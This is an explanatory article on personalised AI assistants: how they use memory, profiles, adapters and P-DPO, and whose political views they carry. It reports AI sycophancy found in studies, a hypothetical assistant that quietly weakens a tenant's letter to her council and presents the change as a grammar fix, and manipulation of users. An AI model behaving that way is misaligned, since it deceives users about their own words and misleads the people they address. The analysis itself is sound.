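# Personalised AI models and the politics of chatbots: whose views an assistant reflects, and how it can sway its user

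## What a personalised model is and whose views it can carry

A personalised AI model is a chatbot or writing assistant whose answers depend on information it holds about the user, such as a job, a home town, a way of writing or perhaps a political opinion. Two people can therefore get different replies to the same question. Companies build these models mainly because users want them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, which adds that personalisation also keeps people using the product for longer.

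A personalised assistant also has tendencies that don't come from the user, because the company that trained it chose what counts as a good answer. It is hard to make that choice neutrally on political subjects. An answer about taxes or rents may therefore mix the user's views with other people's, and the user usually can't tell which is which.

### How a company builds a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithms adjust these weights during training when the model makes mistakes, and the layers gradually learn patterns that no programmer specified.

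Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts what comes next in passages from a huge general collection of text, and each error shifts its weights a little. After this stage, it can continue almost any document in the same style and from the same point of view, whether that document is a tenants' union leaflet or a landlords' association brief.

Post-training turns that program into an assistant. The maker (the company or group that trains the model) supplies example answers, pays people to rate competing answers, or writes rules and trains the model to follow them. Somebody has to decide which of two answers about rent control is better, and that decision shapes the model's weights and therefore its later conversations with everyone.

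The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the maker or another business places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. The Future of Privacy Forum reproduces an example from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 that discourages flattery. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon because doing so doesn't change the model's weights.

The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, which is one reason the default choices of a few makers matter so much.

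### Where a user's information gets in

Suppose a tenant who favours rent control asks an assistant to write a letter to her city council. The assistant can learn about her in several ways, most obviously from the request itself. If she writes "I support the cap", the model can use that statement.

A user profile is a text description of the user that the system adds to the model's input. The user may write it, or software may infer it. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents MyScholarQA, a research assistant that uses inferred profiles. A scientist picks some papers, and a language model infers statements about the scientist from them, citing the passage behind each one. The scientist can edit or switch off any statement before the system uses it.

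Memory does something similar with past conversations, with less work for the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024 the chatbot kept a list of saved notes, but it mostly needed a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on the chat history and picks out material by itself, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system around that process. Even if our tenant never told ChatGPT to remember her politics, a complaint about her landlord in March could still shape a letter in October.

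Users can review and correct a summary of what the memory contains, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* notes that they cannot see all of it. Even with memory switched off, models can often see a user's full name, approximate location and some usage data, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

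Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as the tenant's old letters and emails. A person can read and delete a profile because it is text, but once the tenant's letters have altered millions of weights, there is no separate text about her to delete. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that deletion may be difficult when user data has become part of training.

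### Style, preferences and beliefs

When people say an assistant "knows" them, they can mean at least three different things. Style is how a person writes, including her sentence length, her favourite words and how soon she gets to the point. Preferences are the kinds of answers she likes, such as short ones without caveats. Beliefs are what she thinks is true or right, such as that the city should cap rents.

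A system can get one of these right and miss the others. A letter might have the tenant's rhythm and vocabulary but argue for the wrong policy, or it might argue for her policy in the voice of a press office. The second is closer to what researchers have found. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants listed the details they wanted in a text, such as the facts behind an apology, and a model drafted it. To see whether the drafts had picked up each person's style from those notes, the researchers compared drafts for the same person with drafts for different people. Drafts for the same person were no more alike, so the style stayed generic even though the model had each person's content to work from.

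Tests of style have the opposite gap, since they don't measure whether a model can reproduce a person's beliefs. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what the new text should contain, then measured whether the result could pass as the same author's work. The models struggled and often wrote in a generic style. Because the summary supplied the content, even a model that passed could argue either side of the rent debate in the tenant's voice.

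Preferences are easy to confuse with beliefs. OpenAI's examples of preferences that memory should follow include not wanting a certain person mentioned again, being vegetarian, and living near San Francisco, which makes local suggestions relevant. A chatbot can act on all of these without assuming anything about what the user believes. Some vegetarians believe that killing animals is wrong and others just dislike meat, and the same recipe would suit both, but the same letter to a newspaper about farming would not.

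A user's reactions can also mislead a system that learns from them. The tenant may give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with her, which is evidence of what pleases her. It does not show that she wants agreement when she asks a factual question, much less that the agreeable answer was correct.

Beliefs may be the hardest to infer, since people state them rarely and partially. Being a tenant is weak evidence that someone supports rent control, and a system that treats it as proof is applying a stereotype. MyScholarQA shows how an inference can look sound and still misdescribe someone. Its profiles separate a researcher's beliefs from their writing style. In automatic tests with simulated users, 97% of the best-scoring model's inferences did not contradict the papers they cited. Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 real users for 90 minutes each, and those users found nine kinds of flaw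 that the automatic tests had missed. One was overclaiming, where the profile generalised about a person from something true of only some of their papers. The team also asked language models to predict how satisfied the users would be, but the models never did better than always guessing the most common rating.

Twenty-one researchers is a small and unusual sample, and their papers record their opinions far more clearly than a chat history would. This suggests that an ordinary user's political beliefs will be harder to infer.

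### Whose views can show in an answer

The views in an answer can come from the user, through her request, her profile and the assistant's memory of her, and from the model's maker, through its choice of training text, its post-training and its system prompt.

A business that deploys the model may add further instructions in a system prompt. If the tenant writes her letter with an assistant inside her landlord's app, the landlord's company may have written that prompt. A line such as "do not criticise our rental policies" would then affect her letter without her seeing the instruction.

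A model can also carry the views of the people who wrote its training text. There are very many of them, and most don't know they contributed. Their views differ, and they are not a fair sample of humanity, because some languages and groups account for far more of the available text than others. The model can reproduce an opinion that was common in that text even if nobody at its maker holds it.

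The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes personalisation, which adapts a system to one user, from personality, which is the system's character or voice. A system can have a personality without any personalisation. Where a maker's politics show, they are mostly like personality, in that even a new user with no history encounters them.

It is hard to tell from an answer what shaped it. The same cautious letter about rent control could result from raters who liked balance, an instruction from the business deploying the model, or training data in which most letters to councils are polite and vague.

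### The rent-control letter

Now give the tenant's request some detail. Her council will vote next month on a 3% limit on annual rent increases. Her own rent went up by 18% this year. She asks the assistant for a letter supporting the limit, and it could produce any of these:

> **The advocate's letter.** "I urge you to adopt the 3% cap. My rent rose 18% this year. No household can plan around increases like that, and the council has the power to stop them."

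The softened letter reads, "I ask the council to consider a balanced package of measures, which might include some limit on increases, to support renters while encouraging new housing."

> **The two-sided letter.** "I urge you to adopt the 3% cap. My rent rose by 18% this year. Opponents argue that caps lead owners to build less and sell off rental flats, and the council should weigh that risk."

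The advocate got the letter she asked for. Nobody expects a petition to a council to be balanced, and the council will hear from landlords as well. But if a council member raises the effect on new building, she will have no reply ready, and she may come away more confident in her case than the evidence justifies. The letter also depends on how well the assistant understands her view. If the assistant had guessed her position from her tenancy, the same text would attribute views to her that she had not expressed.

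A cautious council might respond better to the softened letter, and a friend could reasonably suggest that tone, but a friend would tell her about the change. The assistant has weakened her demand from "adopt the cap" to "consider a package" without telling her, and the letter still carries her signature. If she reads it quickly, she may think the assistant only improved the wording. If the softening comes from the maker's training, it could affect every tenant who asks for help, giving the council a false picture of what its residents want.

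She may learn something from the two-sided letter, and a council might respect a writer who admits the other side has a point. But the letter also uses some of her limited space for her opponents' argument, which she didn't ask for and the letter doesn't answer. The assistant could have put the objection in a separate note to her and let her decide whether to include it. The assistant would also be partisan if it added the opposing case to her letter but didn't add the tenants' case when a landlord asked for a letter against the cap.

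### Sycophancy, slant, persuasion and manipulation

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the assistant should correct or disagree with them. The advocate's letter is not sycophantic, since she asked for advocacy. But it would be sycophantic if she asked whether rent caps reduce new building and the assistant played down evidence that they do because its memory lists her as a supporter. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that post-training can contribute to sycophancy because human raters may favour answers that satisfy users over answers that challenge them.

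Slant is a systematic tilt of a model's answers towards one political side. Establishing it would require a consistent difference in how the assistant handles many requests, including mirror-image ones from landlords, so a single softened letter is not enough. Slant can also vary with the user. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's election answers leaned very slightly further towards the user's own party when memory was on.

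The other two terms, persuasion and manipulation, describe ways of changing a user's mind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. Manipulation also includes bypassing someone's judgement without lying, such as by playing on a tenant's fear of eviction. An assistant persuades the tenant if it shows her a study on rent caps and leaves her free to dismiss it, but manipulates her if it invents the study, even if the conclusion is right.

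A slanted assistant may fail to persuade anyone, and an assistant with no consistent slant can still manipulate one user to the left and the next to the right. The tenant's softened letter is hard to classify. If she notices the change and accepts it, there is little to object to, but if the assistant presents it as a grammar correction, it has deceived her about her own letter, whether or not her opinion changes.

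### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Far fewer, 8%, said they used them for election information in a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, shortly before the midterms (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026).

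Other surveys give much higher numbers, and the Center for Information Technology Policy puts the range at 8% to 40% of adults, depending on how the question is asked. The top figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The population surveyed also matters. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44% do so at least occasionally or gave no clear answer. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) asked registered voters in May about their plans, and 15% expected to seek political information from chatbots. Verasight's question about politics covers more than one election, and some of the voters in the Caucus AI survey may not follow through on their plans. Pew's 8% is the safest figure for deliberate use in the 2026 campaign, though it probably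 misses people who read the AI summary above their search results.

Most of that 8% wanted facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the survey, lists the most common purposes as finding out candidates' positions (76%) and checking claims heard elsewhere (71%). Forty percent of these users, or around 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

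The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described one such voter, a self-described liberal Democrat named Taylor, who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Taylor had included her politics in the question, so Claude did not have to infer them.

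## How a model is fitted to one person

A system has to keep what Taylor, the Los Angeles voter, told Claude about her politics if a later conversation is to start from it. It can keep that information as text that it adds to the model's input, or as numbers that training has adjusted to suit her. The big assistants rely mainly on text, while many researchers have worked on the numbers. When 530 people compared the results blind in one study, they preferred the models with adjusted numbers, but most of the gain came from training on everybody's ratings together and little from training on each person's own.

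### Profiles, memory summaries and retrieval

The simplest method is to put a profile of the user in the system prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, built such profiles for a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. All participants first filled in a long survey. For one group, a language model turned the answers into plain sentences (the trait "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges"), which went into the system prompt for every session. Longer profiles cost more to run because the operator pays for their tokens (words or pieces of words) in every conversation.

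Another group in the trial got memory summaries. At the end of each day, a model summarised all of a participant's sessions so far, and the next day's system prompt included that summary. The operator also has to pay for the summarising, and anything the summary omits is missing from the next conversation. The expense matters at scale. OpenAI began offering its rebuilt memory to free users only after cutting the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth. Akbulut and colleagues found that how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on either kind of personalisation.

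Retrieval suits material that is too long to summarise well, such as years of email. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the model's input. Again the weights don't change, but retrieval requires an index, a search and some extra tokens. For our tenant, retrieval could find the email announcing her 18% rent rise and supply the exact date, which a profile would probably leave out.

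Even very large models need this kind of selection. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that limit by orders of magnitude. The system therefore picks out and condenses what seems relevant, a step Google calls "context packing".

With all three text methods, models tend to use personal information whether or not it helps. Venkatachary gives the example of a coffee lover who asks for an Australian travel itinerary and gets one full of coffee shops. Gemini might also recommend heavy metal concerts to someone who has only bought such tickets for a brother.

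In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is, using 1,700 questions built around the long chat histories of 20 people. They ran several models with and without memory and scored them on avoiding irrelevant personal references, repetition and undue agreement with the user. Adding memory or retrieval lowered the scores by 26% to 61%. The systems fetched memories even for questions that had nothing to do with the user, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Plain retrieval lowered scores less than elaborate systems that build up a profile of the user, but one of those systems, MEMOS, recalled facts much better than plain retrieval in a separate test (78% against 49%).

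### A small set of weights for each user

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a system trains on one user's history and switches on when that user is present. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model's weights form large grids of numbers. LoRA freezes a grid and adds a correction that is the product of two thin grids, which keeps the adapter small. In the notation of *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025), the output for an input x changes from W₀x to W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the frozen grid and training adjusts only the thin grids, B and A. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

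Sixty-four such pairs contain 4.19 million numbers, the size of each private adapter in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026). For 1,024 users, these adapters take up 8.6 gigabytes. *PLUME* (2026) describes the storage and memory requirements as prohibitive when there are many users. Each user also needs a separate training run, and probably another once her history has grown. To avoid these separate runs, *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* proposes a network that generates an adapter directly from a user's profile.

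Adapters can also go wrong in ways that a text profile can't. When a user has little data, an adapter may overfit, meaning it learns chance details of a short history. Training on a narrow body of text, such as one person's own writing, can also damage the model's existing abilities, including following instructions. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) attributes that damage to training without mixing in general text, and notes that LoRA disturbs the model less than full fine-tuning does.

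It isn't clear that an adapter works better than retrieval. In Sui and colleagues' tests with Llama 2, a model from 2023, private adapters got 61.9% of answers right on one classification task, compared with 55.2% for retrieval. On another, retrieval was slightly ahead, at 81.7% to 80.1%.

Sui and colleagues also found that a good part of what each personal adapter had learned was common to everyone. They took adapters from one group of users and identified 32 directions in which these tended to change the model, fewer than 1% of the directions available. The same 32 directions accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of the change in adapters from people outside the group.

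Their own system, LINEUP, therefore keeps one bank of corrections for all users and fits just eight numbers to each person. It scored best on all 12 measures across six tasks, including 64.5% on the first classification task. Storage for 1,024 users took about 151 megabytes in total. The tasks test abilities such as predicting the rating a user gave, so the results are better evidence that the system can capture tastes and habits than that it can capture political beliefs.

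### Learned user embeddings and P-DPO

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A learned user embedding is a few extra lists that don't correspond to any word. Training sets their values so that the model's answers suit the user, and the system puts them before her messages, where a written profile would otherwise go. Some designs combine this with an adapter. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems in which all users share one adapter and an embedding identifies each user.

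*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO), a method that learns these embeddings from people's choices. The data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the user preferred. If the tenant asks for her letter about the rent cap and picks a blunt draft over a hedged one, P-DPO keeps her user number with that choice.

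Standard preference training ignores who made each choice, and Li and colleagues prove that this makes it amount to a majority vote. If 70% of raters prefer the longer of two summaries, the model learns that the longer one is better for everybody, including the 30% who disagreed.

A completely separate embedding for each user would take a lot of numbers and a lot of ratings. P-DPO can build each embedding out of a common stock instead:

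e = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

The vectors v₁ to v_K are the same for all users, and only the mixing weights w₁ to w_K are specific to the tenant. If K is 10, ten numbers represent her. People with similar tastes end up with similar mixing weights, so they benefit from each other's ratings. Nobody decides in advance what the vectors mean, so v₃ has no label such as "bluntness". The tenant could not read her ten numbers and correct them as she could a written profile. P-DPO also learns an embedding for a generic user, which it uses for people who have never rated anything.

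During training, the method compares the current model with a frozen copy from before training. For each answer it takes a log-ratio, the natural logarithm of the answer's probability now divided by its probability under the frozen copy. A log-ratio of 0 means no change, +4 means the answer has become about 55 times as likely, and −2 means it is about a seventh as likely. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is this for one preference pair:

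loss = −α · ln σ(β(a − b)) − (1 − α) · ln σ(β(a₀ − b₀))

a and b are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers when the model has the user's embedding, and a₀ and b₀ are the same log-ratios with the generic embedding. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. α sets the balance between the user-specific and generic terms, and β scales the gaps, which controls how far training moves the model from the frozen copy.

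In this example, β = 0.1 and α = 0.5. With the tenant's embedding, the log-ratio is +4 for the blunt letter and −2 for the hedged one. With the generic embedding, it is +1 for the blunt letter and 0 for the hedged one.

- With her embedding, the gap is 4 − (−2) = 6, and β turns it into 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the loss is about 0.44.
- With the generic embedding, the gap is 1, which becomes 0.1. Since σ(0.1) is about 0.52, the loss is about 0.64.
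- The total is 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.64, or about 0.54.

Before any training, every log-ratio is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The model has since learned something about this pair, and more about the tenant's choice than about the generic user's.

Training then adjusts the parameters to widen the two gaps. Only the user-specific term changes the tenant's mixing weights, and only the generic term changes the generic user's. Both terms change the shared vectors and the weights of the model itself. A term has more influence when its gap is still small, so in this example the generic term affects the shared parts somewhat more, other things being equal. Because the user-specific term also changes those parts, the tenant's taste for blunt letters slightly affects other users too. Deleting her mixing weights later would not reverse that.

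The first experiment by Li and colleagues shows that this kind of training can carry a preference to its literal extreme. They used ten people's comparisons of summaries and relabelled the choices as if seven of the people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. For those three, the trained model wrote nothing. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because an empty summary is the shortest one possible. But a choice between two answers shows only which one a person prefers, not how much further in that direction she wants the model to go, so a tenant who prefers the blunter of two letters may not want the bluntest letter a model can write.

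On real preference data, P-DPO beat standard preference training in 62% to 66% of comparisons. But there were only 76 comparisons, ties counted as a win for both sides, and the language model GPT-4o judged the responses by simulating each user.

### What 530 people preferred

Those real preferences came from PRISM, a dataset from 2023. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described themselves and the behaviour they wanted from an AI, then talked with language models and gave about 68,000 ratings of the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited the participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. These people could judge a model that had learned from their own ratings.

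Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- A personal fine-tuned model, which used P-DPO and had an embedding for that participant.
- A pooled fine-tuned model, which learned from all the PRISM ratings without regard to who gave them.
- The generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which was the starting point for both fine-tuned models.
- A Llama model with a profile in its system prompt. Some participants got a profile with only facts such as age, gender and employment, and others got one that also summarised their preferences.

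Participants wrote a prompt, saw an answer from each of four models and chose their favourite. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating each out of 100. They did this four times, once each on any topic they liked, something that mattered to them, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing.

| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with the generic model | Average length of first answer |
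|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points | 355 characters |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points | 355 characters |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points | 262 characters |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personal fine-tuning scored 1.46 points out of 100 higher than pooled fine-tuning, a statistically significant but small difference, and when people ranked the models after a full conversation there was no reliable difference. This fits what Sui and colleagues found inside the adapters. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model may also personalise a little without knowing who the user is, because different people ask different questions and the model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like.

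The last column of the table suggests another explanation, which is that people preferred longer answers. An extra 100 characters in the first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of it being the favourite. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared, and so did most of the penalty for profiles. The personal model kept a significant lead over the generic one, so length didn't fully explain its appeal.

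Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic. A language model graded the conversations on a ten-point scale, and the two fine-tuned models together scored half a point higher for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more points in the rating, and specific, concrete answers went with an increase more than twice as large. These results show that training on quick human ratings can make a model more sycophantic, whoever gave the ratings. They don't show that knowing the individual user makes a model flatter her, because one of the two fine-tuned models was the pooled model.

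The participants gave active ways for an assistant to learn about them, such as stating preferences or rating answers, an average acceptability of 74 out of 100, against 53 for passive methods that infer things about the user. They rated the use of physiological responses and psychological traits lowest. Chat history was in the middle, since people found it useful but felt it left them less in control. P-DPO fits these preferences well because it learns from ratings that people give on purpose.

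### Simulated users

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users because paying hundreds of people for an hour each is expensive. Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. Overall, the simulated users scored the four models much as people had. But when GPT-4o judged the participants' real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the participants' own ranking on the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

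GPT-4o was poor at matching individual people's preferences. Given a person's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it held its own conversations in the person's place, the figure fell to 32%. People's own ratings and rankings didn't always agree either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time.

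The simulated users were also strongly biased by the order of the models. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model in first position best in 45% of trials and the one in last position best in 7%. They were much more agreeable than real users, who almost never flattered the chatbot.

The difference in topics matters most for politics. The simulated users liked to discuss safe policy questions such as remote work and universal basic income, while only the real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. A company could test a personalised assistant on thousands of simulated users without learning how it handles the most divisive subjects. Newer simulators may do better than GPT-4o given a short profile, but simulated users had also missed flaws in MyScholarQA, and the early results for P-DPO relied on simulated users as judges.

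### Current assistants

The method that came last in *PRISM-X*, adding text about the user to the prompt, is roughly what the large assistants do. This result doesn't show that their makers chose badly, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did little to optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better in leading systems, and an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 is a poor guide to how well a 2026 flagship uses a profile. Using a 70-billion-weight version made little difference, which is some evidence against this view, but that model is still modest by current standards.

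The small gap between personal and pooled fine-tuning is harder to dismiss, because both models had the same base and the same data. The gap could still grow with more recent and plentiful data, since the PRISM participants had given only about 45 ratings each, on average, two years before the test. Someone who uses an assistant every day reveals far more. The rise in sycophancy probably carries over to bigger models, since their makers also train on human ratings.

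The companies' own pages from 2026 describe saved text, summaries and retrieval, but none mentions a separate adapter or learned embedding for each user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing guidance from the user. A "Sources" note under an answer can show which of these contributed, but it may not show them all. Removing a fact can take several steps, because deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory saved from it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55% in 2025 to 71% in 2026.

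Google's Gemini uses custom instructions, past chats and connected apps to personalise its answers. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes this as optional, and Google doesn't yet offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria. Personal information can also reach the weights that all users share. According to Venkatachary, Google doesn't train directly on a user's Gmail inbox, but it does train on prompts, responses, and the summaries and excerpts used to produce the responses. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns this off.

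Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves memories as separate topics, which the user can read, edit or delete. Memory is on by default for personal accounts, but it leaves out politics, religious beliefs, health and similar subjects unless the user opts in. If the tenant mentions that she supports the rent cap, Claude should not save it by default. On a paid plan she can still ask Claude to search her old conversations, and Anthropic lists no exclusion for politics from those searches. OpenAI's page describes no default exclusion of sensitive subjects for ChatGPT and warns only that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

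## Writing, tutoring and speaking for a person

Assistants now use most of what they remember about a person for small conveniences, such as leaving meat out of a recipe. More ambitious uses include writing in her name, teaching her, and acting for her when she isn't there. To write for her, an assistant mainly needs to know her style. To teach her, it needs some knowledge of what she understands and what interests her, and to act for her, it needs to know her beliefs. Models trained on a lot of one author's text can now imitate that author's style very well. But a leading model given a two-hour interview with a person and a set of her survey answers still gets more than a quarter of her other survey answers wrong.

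### Drafting in someone's own style

Writing well takes time and training, which people don't have in equal amounts. Our tenant competes for the council's attention with landlords who can pay a press office. An assistant that drafts her letter in her own voice would save her an evening. For someone who can no longer write because of illness, it could restore that ability.

In an early example from 2023, Porsdam Mann and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on their own published papers. The four resulting models, called AUTOGEN, drafted introductions to papers from a title and an abstract. The team judged these drafts better than ordinary GPT-3's. Its reply to critics, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, describes that evaluation as informal, so AUTOGEN mainly showed that the approach was feasible.

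*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a much stricter test. The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative-writing programmes, and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The models were first prompted with instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabelled human and AI passages side by side. No writer judged their own work.

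In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, the expert readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the model was only prompted. After fine-tuning, experts chose the AI passage an estimated 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style and 58% of the time for quality. The estimates for general readers were 80% and 70%. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost of training and running a model was $81 per author.

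The passages were short, and the experiment didn't measure the other abilities needed to write a whole book. The amount of training text made little difference to the results, but even the smallest collection was a published author's complete works, so this may not hold for people who have written less.

Most people who want a model to write like them would start by putting a few samples of their writing in the prompt. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested this with 400 everyday authors and five samples each. Software trained to tell whether two texts have the same author accepted about 96% of the imitated emails as the real person's writing, but only 50% to 66% of the forum posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts. The email figure overstates how well the models imitate people, because it was about 85% even when they had no samples. The models always worked from a summary of the real email, and the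 matching content probably made the two texts look related.

Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly helped, and choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse. For emails, a second program had the right author among its top five guesses 69% of the time with random samples and 36% with topic-matched ones. Retrieval normally selects passages on the same topic, so an assistant that uses it to copy a style may be picking the wrong examples. For the tenant's letter, the assistant might do better to take the facts from her emails about housing and the style from a mix of all her writing.

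Fine-tuning a model on years of an ordinary person's email might be enough to imitate them well, but neither study tested this. One fine-tuned only on celebrated authors, and the other didn't fine-tune at all.

### Why assisted writing grows more alike

People who write with the same assistant tend to produce similar texts, even when the assistant improves each one. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) calls this homogenisation and defines it as reduced diversity across users' outputs, whether in claims, examples or phrasing. It is noticeable only to someone who reads several of the texts. For example, a council that receives forty letters with the same three arguments in the same order may treat them as one form letter.

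Controlled experiments mostly support this. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several of them. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. In a brainstorming experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people felt more productive, but their ideas became more similar. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports evidence that a model's help can shift culturally distinct writing towards the styles best represented in its training data, and can move writers towards the opinions it tends to express.

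*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a comparison based on 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra GPT-4 essay. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the GPT-4 essays had no human co-author, and a student who edits an AI draft may put variety back.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI used it noticeably in their essays, yet length, readability and range of vocabulary hardly changed, and organisation improved by 0.31 standard deviations. These results don't necessarily point the other way, because the measures describe each essay separately, and a class could score well on all of them even if every student made the same point.

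Imitating each person's style would fix only part of the problem. Forty tenants could each send the council a letter in their own voice and still make the same three arguments, because the arguments come from the shared model. An assistant that first asked each tenant what had happened to them would probably produce more varied letters than one that copied their sentence length.

### Credit and blame for the text

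Many people seem to think the tenant deserves credit for a letter that a model wrote in her style. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) presented a related case to 1,802 people in the US, the UK, China and Singapore. A character called Robin publishes a useful blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand, used a standard chatbot, or used a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated how much credit Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

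Participants in the US and Singapore gave Robin 18 more points of credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one, and those in the UK gave 14 more. In China the difference was 5 points and could have been due to chance. In the three countries with usable data on the handwritten version, Robin's credit for using the personalised model wasn't reliably lower than for writing by hand. Other participants read that the post was full of harmful disinformation, and personalisation made little or no difference to how much they blamed Robin. One American said that people are responsible for what they publish under their own name.

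The philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts that people deserve credit for what AUTOGEN writes in their style. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* reports his argument that a fully competent AUTOGEN would be a kind of academic clone. When other scholars write in the style of the philosopher Saul Kripke, nobody counts the result as Kripke's achievement, and Nyholm sees no reason to treat a machine's imitation differently. AUTOGEN's creators reply that they intend co-creation, in which a person checks, edits and takes responsibility for the text. *Authorship and ChatGPT* explains that someone has to do this because a chatbot's text has no author whom a reader could ask to explain or justify it.

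Robin only skimmed the post, so the creators' defence doesn't cover the case that participants judged generously. Participants may also have overestimated how much of the text came from Robin, since a model with little of Robin's writing to learn from would rely mostly on other people's writing. A practical test for the tenant is whether she could defend the letter if a council member phoned her about it, and she could certainly explain the 18% rent rise.

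### Adapting to a pupil

A good private tutor notices that a pupil is stuck on algebra because she never understood fractions, and teaches those first. A teacher with thirty pupils often can't do this. An AI tutor could give every child some of that attention, including children whose parents can't pay for a tutor.

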